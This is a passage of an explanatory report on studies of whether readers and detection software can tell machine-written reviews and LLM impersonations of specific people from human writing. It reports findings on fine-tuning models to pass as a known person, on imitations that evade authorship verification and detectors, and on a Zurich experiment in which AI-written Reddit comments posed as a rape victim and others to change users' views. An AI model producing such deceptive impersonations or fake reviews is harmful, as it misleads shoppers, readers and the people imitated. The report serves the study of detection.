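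In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) controlled for subject matter. For each type of writing, they took one text by an outsider and had GPT-4o rewrite it in each target's style. The targets came from collections of emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. The researchers then tested the results with six verification methods, three based on counting and three on neural networks.

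Each method produced a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the target as author and negative if it favours someone else. Most of the scores were negative, but those from AdHominem, one of the neural methods, were often near zero, meaning the evidence didn't clearly favour either. The evidence against the target as author was strongest for the imitation tweets and weakest for the emails.

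Zeng and Nini tried four styles of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence, and the most elaborate had the model write three plans, pick one, write five drafts and pick one of those. No style was consistently better than the others. Gupta and Ishihara likewise found only small differences between their two prompts for most models, so cleverer wording doesn't seem to make the imitations much closer.

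Two of the neural methods, including LUAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by the wrong person. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations, in relative terms. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o's wording, which was more varied and less repetitive than the targets' own in emails, texts and tweets. A method that looks for a person's recurring phrases therefore won't find enough of them. Zeng and Nini also suspect that the neural methods may be detecting general signs of machine writing. If so, some of these rejections are better evidence that a machine wrote the text than that it matched the person's style poorly.

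Rewriting is a rather hard way to imitate someone, since some of the outsider's wording may survive. Zeng and Nini also tested only what an unskilled attacker might do. More strategic attacks can do far better. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) achieved impersonation success rates of up to 78% against verification software.

### Judges who know the person

Unlike the experiments above, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge the imitations. All 114 participants knew at least one of the 12 people being imitated. A participant exchanged typed messages for three minutes with either the real person or a model posing as that person, and then decided which it had been. The topics ranged from pineapple on pizza, where style mattered most, to favourite holidays, where the model needed to know something about the person's life. The researchers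 delayed the models' replies to match the real person's typing speed.

The models that relied on prompting had a sample of the person's chats and a store of facts drawn from years of messages. Participants mistook GPT-4o for the real person in 5% of conversations, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. These models tended to be too polished and much too enthusiastic.

Fine-tuning worked better, even though Shi and colleagues used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 500 examples of a person's replies, it passed in 25% of conversations, the same as the best prompted model. With 4,000 examples it reached 35%, and with the full message history 42%. Adding the store of facts raised this to 44%, but the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. The computing cost for training was less than $5. The fine-tuned models had their own weakness, changing the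 subject abruptly.

Participants knew what the study was about and were on their guard, so they believed their own friends were real in only 70.5% of conversations. The best imitation's 44% should therefore be compared with 70.5%, not 100%. The imitation was clearly worse than the real person, but by less than 44% alone would suggest.

Participants who seldom texted the person found it hard to spot imitations, even if they were good friends or siblings. Familiarity with someone's writing seems to help more than a close relationship, and people who follow a reviewer may have read dozens of their reviews, though many have never met them. The participants were mostly computer science students in their early twenties, so older or less technical people might have done worse.

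The most reliable way to expose a model was to ask it something current, such as what it thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where it was at that moment. Readers of a review can't ask questions and have only a single finished text, which the forger could spend any amount of time editing.

A newer experiment let judges compare the imitation with the real person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using prompts and a search through ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the researcher and the system at the same time, for up to ten minutes, and had to say which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, a friend pretending to be the researcher took the researcher's place, and the judges picked the system in seven.

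These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with guessing and with a true success rate of about 80%. The comparison with human impersonators is still useful, because it shows what a skilled acquaintance could do without a model. If larger studies confirm that a model imitates someone better than that person's friends can, imitating a person well will no longer require a talented mimic.

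Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, found that acquaintances could still tell a person's real answers from imitations. They too used about ten years of one volunteer's messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with five machine-written ones, and ranked all six by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any of the imitations. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, did not.

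Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved small talk, where brevity and tone matter, and that searching past messages helped with opinions. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, natural answer about mysteries and science fiction, while the model that searched named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Combining the two methods worked best. A reviewer's followers presumably notice both how the reviewer writes and what they like and dislike.

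### Why people miss what software catches

Zeng and Nini describe a case in which a man imitated his wife's writing without a language model. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, in 2012 and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the linguists who examined the emails could tell that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she had.

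Starbuck copied what a reader would notice. Verification software also measures what readers don't notice, such as how varied someone's vocabulary is, how often they repeat a phrase, and which small words they put next to each other. The software also checks every text equally closely, while readers need a reason to become suspicious. The participants in Shi and colleagues' study had been warned, but the best model still fooled them in 44% of conversations.

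People have an advantage over software in other respects. Many verification methods try to ignore the subject of a text, since two people can write about the same product, but a friend pays attention to it. Wellyanto and colleagues' participants said they relied on facts about the person's life and on personality as well as on style. A forgery with the right style but the wrong opinions might therefore pass the software's test without convincing anyone who knows the person.

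None of these studies tested people and software on the same imitations, which limits the comparison between them. The friends judged chats and short answers, while the software classified longer texts by other models. Gupta and Ishihara, like Zeng and Nini, acknowledge that an imitation their software rejects might still convince a human reader. This matters a great deal for impersonation on a review site, because the forger aims to persuade the reviewer's followers, and the software is an obstacle only if the platform runs it.

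### What fine-tuning changes

Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because ordinary users don't have enough samples of their writing and keeping a separate model for every user would be expensive. Zeng and Nini also considered it too demanding for the attacker they had in mind. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of casual use but less so for estimating what a forger could achieve, because fine-tuning can change the outcome completely.

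The clearest evidence comes from imitations of literary authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and the prompted models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author and a description of the author's style. Readers then compared one human and one machine imitation with a real passage by the author, and chose the imitation that better captured the style.

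When the machine's imitations came from prompting alone, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, and the preference reversed. The odds ratio they report rose from 0.16 to 8.16. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, so 8.16 means that experts chose the machine's about 74% of the time (74/26 divided by 26/74 is about 8), not eight times as often as the human's. By the same arithmetic, 0.16 means that they chose the machine's about 29% of the time.

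Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the fine-tuned models' output for passages copied from the books and found none, whereas Gemini had copied from the Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had made the prompted versions recognizable as machine-written. Pangram, a leading detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

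These results don't necessarily apply to reviews. The fine-tuned models beat other people's imitations of Atwood, which is easier than passing for Atwood, and each model contributed only one passage to the comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues also didn't run authorship verification on the passages.

The biggest difference between the authors in the study and a typical reviewer is the amount of text they have published. More training text did not make the imitations better, but this doesn't show that a little is enough, because every author in the study had published books. Judging by the price the researchers give for training, even the cheapest author's model used roughly 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A customer with 100 reviews of 150 words each has published 15,000 words. Shi and colleagues' results are more relevant here, since 500 short messages were enough to match the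 best prompting. In their study, more data did improve the quality.

So cost no longer seems a good reason to ignore fine-tuning, though a shortage of text might be, at least for people who have written only a few reviews. The low success rates in the prompting studies probably reflect what a forger can achieve with almost no effort. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model on one reviewer's posts and then checked the results against the 0.265 threshold or showed them to the reviewer's followers.

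## How often can readers tell machine-written reviews from human ones?

Most shoppers have never heard of the people whose reviews they read, so a fake review usually only has to sound like a customer, not any particular person. Researchers test this by mixing human reviews with machine-written ones and asking people to sort them. In most of these experiments, readers did about as well as if they had guessed at random.

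Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, first studied 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The reviews averaged 30 words, more than half contained a misspelling, and about a tenth put words in capitals for emphasis. The researchers picked 25 of these reviews at random and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25 from product information, with instructions based on the features they had found in the real ones. The machine-written reviews were therefore casual, uneven in length and occasionally misspelled.

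The readers were 288 UK adults, recruited to reflect the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each was asked to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and to mark all 50 reviews as "Real" or "Fake". The reviews appeared one at a time, in random order, next to product information. The task was meant to take about ten minutes, or 12 seconds per review.

The readers were right 50.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 67, well above their accuracy, and more confident readers were no more accurate than the others. Accuracy rose slightly during the session and levelled off at around 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Confidence fell steadily over the same period, although the readers received no feedback.

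Scores varied only slightly more than guessing would produce, so the average near 50% is unlikely to hide a few very good readers among many bad ones. The standard deviation was 8 percentage points, compared with about 7 (the square root of 0.25/50) if all 288 people had guessed on every review.

### Separating ability from bias

Readers correctly recognised 65.8% of the human reviews but only 35.8% of the machine-written ones. They called the other 34.2% of the human reviews fake, which is nearly the same rate at which they called machine-written reviews fake. The higher score on human reviews therefore doesn't show that readers were good at recognising them, since a person who ignored the text and answered "fake" at random about 35% of the time would have done about as well.

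The difference between those two shares, 1.6 percentage points, reflects how well the readers could tell machine-written reviews from human ones. The readers were biased toward answering "real", which they did about two times in three, and this bias accounts for nearly all of their apparent success with human reviews.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Let H be the share of machine-written reviews that a reader flags, F the share of human reviews that the same reader flags, and p the base rate of machine-written reviews. F is the false positive rate, with a person in place of the detector. Then

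accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When half the reviews are machine-written, this simplifies to 0.5 + (H − F)/2, which gives 0.508 for these readers. Readers who flag reviews very differently can get the same score. A reader who flagged every machine-written review and 98.4% of the human ones would be right 50.8% of the time, as would a reader who flagged 1.6% of the machine-written reviews and none of the human ones.

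Accuracy also depends on the share of reviews that are machine-written, even if readers' ability to spot them stays the same. If only 5% of reviews were machine-written, the readers in this experiment would be right about 64% of the time, because they usually answer "real" and that would usually be correct. Someone who trusted every review would be right 95% of the time. A review that one of these readers flagged would have a 5.2% chance of being machine-written, compared with 5% for reviews overall, so the flag would be of almost no use to a platform.

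### Experiments with restaurant and hotel reviews

For an earlier study, *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) took 100 Yelp reviews of restaurants from 2019, before tools like ChatGPT were available, and had GPT-4 write 100 similar ones. According to *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*, an article from Yale, where Kovács teaches, republished by the Association of American Universities, participants earned a bonus if they classified at least 16 of 20 reviews correctly, and only 6 of 151 did.

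Someone guessing on all 20 reviews has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so about one in a group of 151 guessers would be expected to do so. Six participants did, so a few probably had some skill, although the group as a whole did not. Younger participants were somewhat better, while gender, education and expertise in AI made no difference. Meng and colleagues also found that younger readers were slightly more accurate, with a weak correlation of −0.14 between age and accuracy, and that familiarity with language models didn't help.

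Kovács's second experiment used new reviews and asked participants to rate them on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that participants thought 53% of the human reviews were by humans, but 64% of the machine-written ones. This failure differs from the one Meng and colleagues found. Readers who can't tell the two kinds of review apart should call both "human" equally often, but these readers seem to have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They were also more confident when they mistook a machine's review for a person's.

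GPT-4 is now an old model, so people have been able to generate convincing fake restaurant reviews for some time. Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025) found a similar result in *Genuine or Fake?*, where 151 consumers made 906 judgements, an average of six each, and were right 53.2% of the time. The margin of error for that many judgements is at least 3 percentage points either way, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Tuomi, Zainal Abidin and colleagues (2025) collected 800 evaluations in *Convincingness of AI-Generated Restaurant Reviews* and also found accuracy close to chance.

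The main evidence on the other side comes from "Bot or Not?", an online quiz described in Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026). It shows each visitor 15 positive hotel reviews drawn at random from a bank of 400. By 20 July 2026 it had recorded 7,066 scores, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 64.8%. With so many scores, chance can't explain the difference from 50%.

These visitors may have done better than the British adults in Meng and colleagues' study for several reasons. People choose to take the quiz, and some take it as part of a training course. Most of the scores came in after *The Guardian* linked to the quiz from a feature on how AI is changing language, and the feature's readers were presumably interested in the subject. Some of the machine-written reviews were also easier to spot because they came from a bare request for a positive review, while others had invented details and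 deliberate typing errors. A careless fraudster might well make a bare request, so the easier reviews are still realistic.

The published average combines results for human and machine-written reviews, so it is hard to say how well visitors can tell them apart. If half of all the reviews shown were machine-written, 64.8% would mean that visitors flagged those about 30 percentage points more often than the human ones. That gap would be far larger than 1.6 points, though visitors' judgments would still be well short of reliable. But the share of machine-written reviews varies from one visitor to the next, and a set can even be entirely human or entirely machine-written. Lancaster University warns that the figures can't be used to estimate how the general public would do.

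### Why the usual clues mislead

Readers who score near 50% may be following clues that have little to do with who wrote the review, rather than choosing at random. Meng and colleagues looked for such clues by counting how many participants judged each review correctly and comparing that count with the review's features.

The star rating had the strongest association with accuracy. As ratings rose, readers became less accurate on human reviews (a correlation of −0.72) and more accurate on machine-written ones (0.75). Both results reflect what Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias", in which readers tended to call highly rated reviews fake whether a person or a machine had written them.

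*The Illusion of Authenticity in Online Reviews* reports five experiments in which people classified reviews as real or fake. The results broadly supported the idea that people generally assume reviews are real, but assume it less readily about positive ones. This extra suspicion is reasonable, since sellers pay for five-star reviews and readers know it. The proposed explanation is that readers almost automatically imagine why somebody might lie. They can easily think of a seller's reason for faking praise, whereas a complaint sounds like an unhappy customer.

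But a reason to lie isn't evidence that a machine wrote the text, and businesses can fake complaints too. Fröhnel and colleagues found that consumers were especially bad at detecting negative machine-written reviews. Participants in Tuomi and colleagues' experiment generally found negative reviews more trustworthy and authentic than positive ones, whether a person or a model had written them. So a restaurant owner who posts machine-written complaints about a competitor can expect readers to believe them more readily than praise for the owner's own food.

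Typing errors are another poor clue. In a pilot study, Kovács found that participants often identified human reviews by their typos, misspellings and capital letters. That was sensible while models wrote clean prose, but the clue lost its value when Kovács asked GPT-4 to include the same quirks. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, readers were somewhat better at recognising human reviews that contained more mistakes, but the correlation of 0.35 across 25 reviews was not statistically significant. The idea that readers take typos as a sign of human writing therefore rests more on what Kovács's pilot participants said than on this correlation.

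Lancaster University points out that polish, repetition, detail and formulaic structure can also seem revealing, but people's writing can contain all of them and a model can avoid them on request. A reader may well give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Experience doesn't necessarily help. In Tuomi and colleagues' study, participants who were very familiar with online reviews were more confident in their judgements than others, but no more accurate.

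### Whether practice helps

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text, at least in longer pieces. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as *National Geographic* and *The New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

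Four of the freelancers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The other five often used models for work such as editing and copywriting. With no training or feedback, they flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and only 3% to 4% of the human ones. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles they judged over five rounds.

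The experts knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, distrusted a neutral tone, and believed that people write more grammatically than machines. In fact machines write more grammatically, as Kovács's pilot participants believed, so inexperienced readers evidently differ in how they think machines write.

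These results seem to conflict with those of Kovács and of Meng and colleagues, who found no benefit from expertise in AI or familiarity with models. This may be partly because familiarity can mean different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may call themselves a regular user, but the best performer in Russell and colleagues' first group edited machine-written text every day. Length probably matters too, since a 30-word review may contain no overused words and has no room for a formulaic structure. The machine-written reviews also imitated the roughness of real ones from the start. Russell and colleagues tested disguised articles, including some that a model had made more human-like, and the majority verdict remained accurate. But they caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of writing, such as social media posts.

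Individual experts were also less reliable with some models. One had caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but caught only 17% when the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when they also disguised that model's articles. According to Russell and colleagues, this expert had relied too much on signs of informality. Another did less well with articles by Claude, a model that expert had never used. Such failures matter less when five people vote than when a shopper decides alone.

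Evidence is mixed on whether people can be taught to detect machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) notes that seeing more human and machine content mixed together online does not improve detection and may make machine text seem more human.

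Immediate feedback appears to work better. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts of about 100 words each and tried to tell which was by a person and which by GPT-4o. Those who learned the answer after each pair became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their performance better. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. The task was easier than judging a review on its own, because participants could compare two texts and knew that exactly one was human. The larger obstacle is that shoppers rarely get feedback. They may find out that a product is bad, but not which of its reviews a model wrote.

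### From an experiment to a shopping page

Meng and colleagues collected about 14,400 judgements, enough to measure these readers' performance precisely. The results are weaker evidence about machine-written reviews in general, because all the judgements concern the same 25 machine-written texts, which one model generated from one set of instructions. Readers might have found other machine-written texts easier or harder to tell from human ones.

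The human reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the machine-written ones 3.9. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 25 reviews of each kind could easily miss a real one. Readers tended to distrust highly rated reviews, so the higher ratings may have led them to flag more of the human reviews. If the ratings had been equal, readers might have told the two kinds apart a little better than 1.6 points suggests.

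Shoppers see many reviews of the same product together, and they can often look up the reviewer's name, photographs and earlier posts. They might notice that a dozen reviews of one blender follow the same pattern, even if each would pass on its own. Flooding a page with fakes is therefore somewhat riskier for the forger than these experiments suggest. On the other hand, participants knew that some of the reviews were fake and were looking for them, while shoppers mostly want to learn about the product. Shoppers will probably flag fewer reviews of either kind, and if so the bias towards "real" is even stronger outside the experiments.

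The experiments also tested only whether people could recognise machine-written text. The human reviews came from Amazon and Yelp, where some reviewers are paid, and nobody checked that each reviewer had used the product or eaten the meal. A participant who judged a glowing human review fake because it sounded paid for would have been marked wrong, though the suspicion may occasionally have been correct.

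All the models in the published experiments on product and restaurant reviews have since been replaced, and no one appears to have repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment with current ones. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists many studies in which people performed at or near chance on texts such as personal statements and psychological advice. In one study with slightly better results, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic excerpts but also mistook 36% of human ones for machine-written.

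In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) used newer models. Eight urologists read 60 summaries of research papers, 15 by the papers' human authors and 45 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Leaving aside the few "unsure" answers, they flagged 38% of the human summaries as machine-written, along with 40% of Claude's, 51% of Gemini's and 57% of GPT-5.5's. They could hardly distinguish Claude's summaries from the human ones, but had some ability to recognise GPT-5.5's. Their confidence didn't predict whether they were right, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

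Results from eight readers of medical prose can't establish how well shoppers would spot machine-written reviews. The differences between models suggest that any single figure for how well people detect AI writing will soon be out of date. Some of the models' writing was hard to recognise even though nobody had told them to disguise it.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted machine-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 after excluding posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total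 number of comments as 1,783.

Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Machine-written comments earned one 17% of the time when the model had only the post, and 18% when it also had a guess at the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. A model fine-tuned on the forum's own successful comments, to match the community's style, managed 9%. That is still well above the human rate, but the other comments evidently didn't owe their persuasiveness to matching that style.

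The researchers also report that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Reddit users read for their own reasons and can usually look at an account's earlier posts, which the participants in Meng and colleagues' study could not do. In those respects, this evidence is closer to ordinary life than any of the experiments with reviews.

Users' silence is weak evidence that the comments deceived them, though, because the researchers didn't ask anyone whether a comment seemed machine-written, and a user who suspected a bot may have moved on without saying so. The comments were also prepared more carefully than most fake reviews. For each reply, the system wrote 16 candidates and had a model choose the best, and a researcher checked the result before it was posted. The finding shows that machine-written comments can circulate for months without being openly challenged, but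 it doesn't provide a detection rate to compare with 35.8%.

The deception drew serious objections. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators, who had not given permission, said the researchers had broken its rules and manipulated its members. The university's ethics commission had approved the study but later formally warned the principal investigator. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment on Users*).

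It is not clear how often readers are right when they accuse a text of being machine-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* raises this problem about the accusations it collected from Amazon. Readers who know AI well may recognise its writing, while others may accuse a human author by mistake, and the accusations alone don't show which is the case.

### Showing readers the reviewer's earlier work

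As far as is known, none of these experiments showed readers a reviewer's past reviews beside an imitation and asked whether the same person wrote both. Meng and colleagues' participants saw information about the product but nothing about the reviewer. The friends in Shi and colleagues' study knew the person being imitated. Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers had a real passage by the author, but they were choosing the better of two imitations. A person who opens a critic's profile to check a surprising review faces a different task from any of these.

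It's unclear whether seeing the reviewer's profile would help readers spot a fake. They could compare the review with the account's earlier ones, but a long record also makes an account look trustworthy, so readers who check a hijacked account may find the forgery more convincing.

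## Can software tell from the text?

Published scores for software that tries to recognise machine-written reviews range from below chance to 99.98%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers tested. General chatbots asked to judge reviews without any preparation have done no better than human readers. A program trained on thousands of examples can be almost perfect on reviews of the same kind, but it may do badly on reviews from other models, prompts or websites.

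### Asking a chatbot

Meng and colleagues tested seven chatbots, all near the top of a popular ranking in March 2025, on the 50 Amazon reviews from their experiment with readers. Each chatbot saw one review at a time, along with the product information, and judged it three times in separate sessions.

The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. The lowest figure, for Google's Gemma-3, may be an error, since its separate scores on real and fake reviews imply about 43%. On average the chatbots caught about 9% of the machine-written reviews, compared with 36% for the human readers. Grok-3 classified every review as real. OpenAI's o1 had written all 25 fakes but classified them as fake in only one of 75 judgements. The chatbots' stated confidence averaged 86 out of 100, higher than the readers' 67.

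DeepSeek-R1 flagged more reviews as machine-written but was no more useful. It flagged 31% of the machine-written reviews and 61% of the human ones, so reversing its answers would have been correct about 65% of the time. With only 50 reviews, this could be luck, or the model may have detected a real difference but matched it to the wrong label.

It is not surprising that o1 couldn't recognise its own reviews. A language model keeps no record of what it has written for other users, and o1 had instructions to make these reviews indistinguishable from ordinary ones on Amazon. Newer models have replaced all seven and may be better judges. Meng and colleagues' results mainly show that a model can write convincing fake reviews without being able to detect them.

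### Training a classifier

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts. Developers collect human reviews, preferably from before language models were common, and generate a comparable set by machine. The program converts each text into numbers and uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Training gradually adjusts the program's parameters so that machine-written examples score higher and human ones lower. The developers then choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer human reviews by mistake but misses more machine-written ones.

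Even simple word counts can work well. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to sort reviews into seven groups, one for human authors and one for each of the six models in their imitation experiment. They counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each review and used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. They never put the same reviewer's texts in both the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar reviewer.

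The program identified the right source about 87% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right one time in seven. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were the hardest to identify. The program recognised less than 74% of them and most often mistook them for human ones, presumably because Gemini had copied many sentences from real reviews.

The most informative words included contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several contractions appear twice in Gupta and Ishihara's list, probably because the program counted curly and straight apostrophes as different characters. If so, some of the program's success came from the style of apostrophe, which a forger could change in seconds.

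Santos and Antonio (2025), in *Improving trust in online reviews*, compared twelve kinds of classifier on hotel reviews. They found that detection improved significantly when the program also had measures of readability, sentiment and grammar. They also found that simple ways of turning words into numbers could be enough when the dataset was simple. According to Santos and Antonio, in 2023 Luo and colleagues combined similar features with an estimate of how likely the text was to be AI-generated.

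Some published detection scores come from systems that use more than the text. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) reports that two models identified more than 97% of computer-generated fakes, but the system also used purchase records and the timing of reviews. The lead researcher, Dina Nawara, named perfect writing as a warning sign, though a fraudster can ask a text generator to include typing errors.

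### How a detector scored 99.98%

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained the highest-scoring detector, described in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, on reviews of businesses. They started with Google reviews from before 2018, each 100 to 300 words long. Language models summarised each review in a sentence or two, and six models then wrote new reviews from the summaries. The researchers used 50 prompts and 117 tones, such as "dramatic", to vary the results.

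They also tried to make the reviews hard to detect. For one batch, they twice told the model to make its review sound more human and to add spelling mistakes. For another, they used software to replace words and insert typing errors. This gave them 78,724 machine-written reviews in all. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that researchers often adapt for sorting text, on 70% of the data and tested it on a part it hadn't seen.

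The 99.98% is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the detector's flags that are right) and recall (the share of machine-written texts that it flags) in the same way as ROUGE-L combines its two fractions. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the human texts and average the two results. This average can be very low even when a detector is right half the time. Another detector from Schäfer and colleagues, trained on news articles, flagged every Google review in the test as machine-written. About half of them were, so precision was about 50% and recall was 100%, for an F1 of about 67%. The F1 for human reviews was 0% because the detector identified none of them, so the average was about 33%.

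The detector trained on Google reviews did almost as badly elsewhere. On RAID, a public collection of texts for testing detectors, it scored 30.4% on Reddit posts, 35.6% on news and 40.6% on film reviews. It caught all the film reviews by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed most of those by Mistral, although its training data included reviews written by a Mistral model.

New models alone did not cause this failure. Schäfer and colleagues also tested the detector on reviews by Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4, none of which had contributed to the training data, and it scored between 99.4% and 100%. Half of these tests used reviews of health apps, also a new subject. But the researchers reused their prompt templates, and they acknowledge that their prompts may leave traces in the text that the detector learned to detect. The results on health apps make this explanation more plausible, though RAID also differs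 in genre and includes text from much older models.

Another detector, trained on the Google reviews and all three parts of RAID, scored above 95% on each. Broader training evidently helps with the kinds of text it includes, but it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other kinds, and fraudsters may use different prompts from the researchers'.

### Why new models and prompts cause trouble

A classifier learns the differences between the human and machine-written reviews in its training data, and those differences can change. Schäfer and colleagues found that machine-written reviews had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, more adjectives, and about 21 more punctuation marks per review. Santos and Antonio's survey of earlier research, however, lists monotonous, repetitive wording as one sign of machine writing. A detector that learned from older models to associate repetition with machines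 might therefore misclassify reviews written by newer models.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test whether a detector works outside its training data, using new prompts, new models, or new kinds of text. Many headline scores come from tests with none of these changes. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, detection performance barely fell on text from new models, but other researchers have found larger drops.

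*Sem-Detect* (2026), for example, tested a detector on academic peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. The detector caught 91% of machine-written reviews when they came from familiar models and prompts, 67% when the models were unfamiliar, and 65% when both were unfamiliar. Precision, the share of flagged reviews that were in fact machine-written, did not fall and was at least 96% in both harder tests, though it could differ on another mix of texts.

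New models can also cause false accusations. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested classifiers on peer reviews from a model left out of their training data. Some classifiers missed the machine-written reviews, while others wrongly flagged a considerable share of human reviews that the model had only polished. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested detectors on text from models released after the training data had been collected, and the share of machine-written text they missed varied widely from model to model. The study concludes that the detectors had learned patterns specific to particular models and datasets.

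These results are for academic or mixed writing, so the exact losses may not apply to product reviews. They are still a reason to distrust any high score on text from familiar sources.

### Audits of commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can retrain them as new models appear, and they have far more data than most researchers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It compared them with an older free detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on the output of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

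Their test set contained 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching text for every human one. The table gives the results for reviews. The share missed is shown as a range across the four models.

| Detector | Human Amazon reviews flagged | Machine-written Amazon reviews missed | Human restaurant reviews flagged | Machine-written restaurant reviews missed |
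|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.75% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1% | 2–7% |
| RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2) | 31% | 26–51% | 52% | 17–33% |

The commercial products did far better than human readers have. The old version of RoBERTa did poorly, but Schäfer and colleagues reached 99.98% with the same underlying model after training it on recent reviews, so the training data seem to matter more than the choice of network.

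The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts on which they tested it. For each kind of text, they chose the threshold that maximized H − F, the share of machine-written texts caught minus the share of human texts flagged. (Meng and colleagues' readers had an H − F of 1.6 percentage points.) For Amazon reviews, Pangram's best threshold was a score of 0.0077 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.5 instead, Pangram flagged no human texts across all kinds of text and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones.

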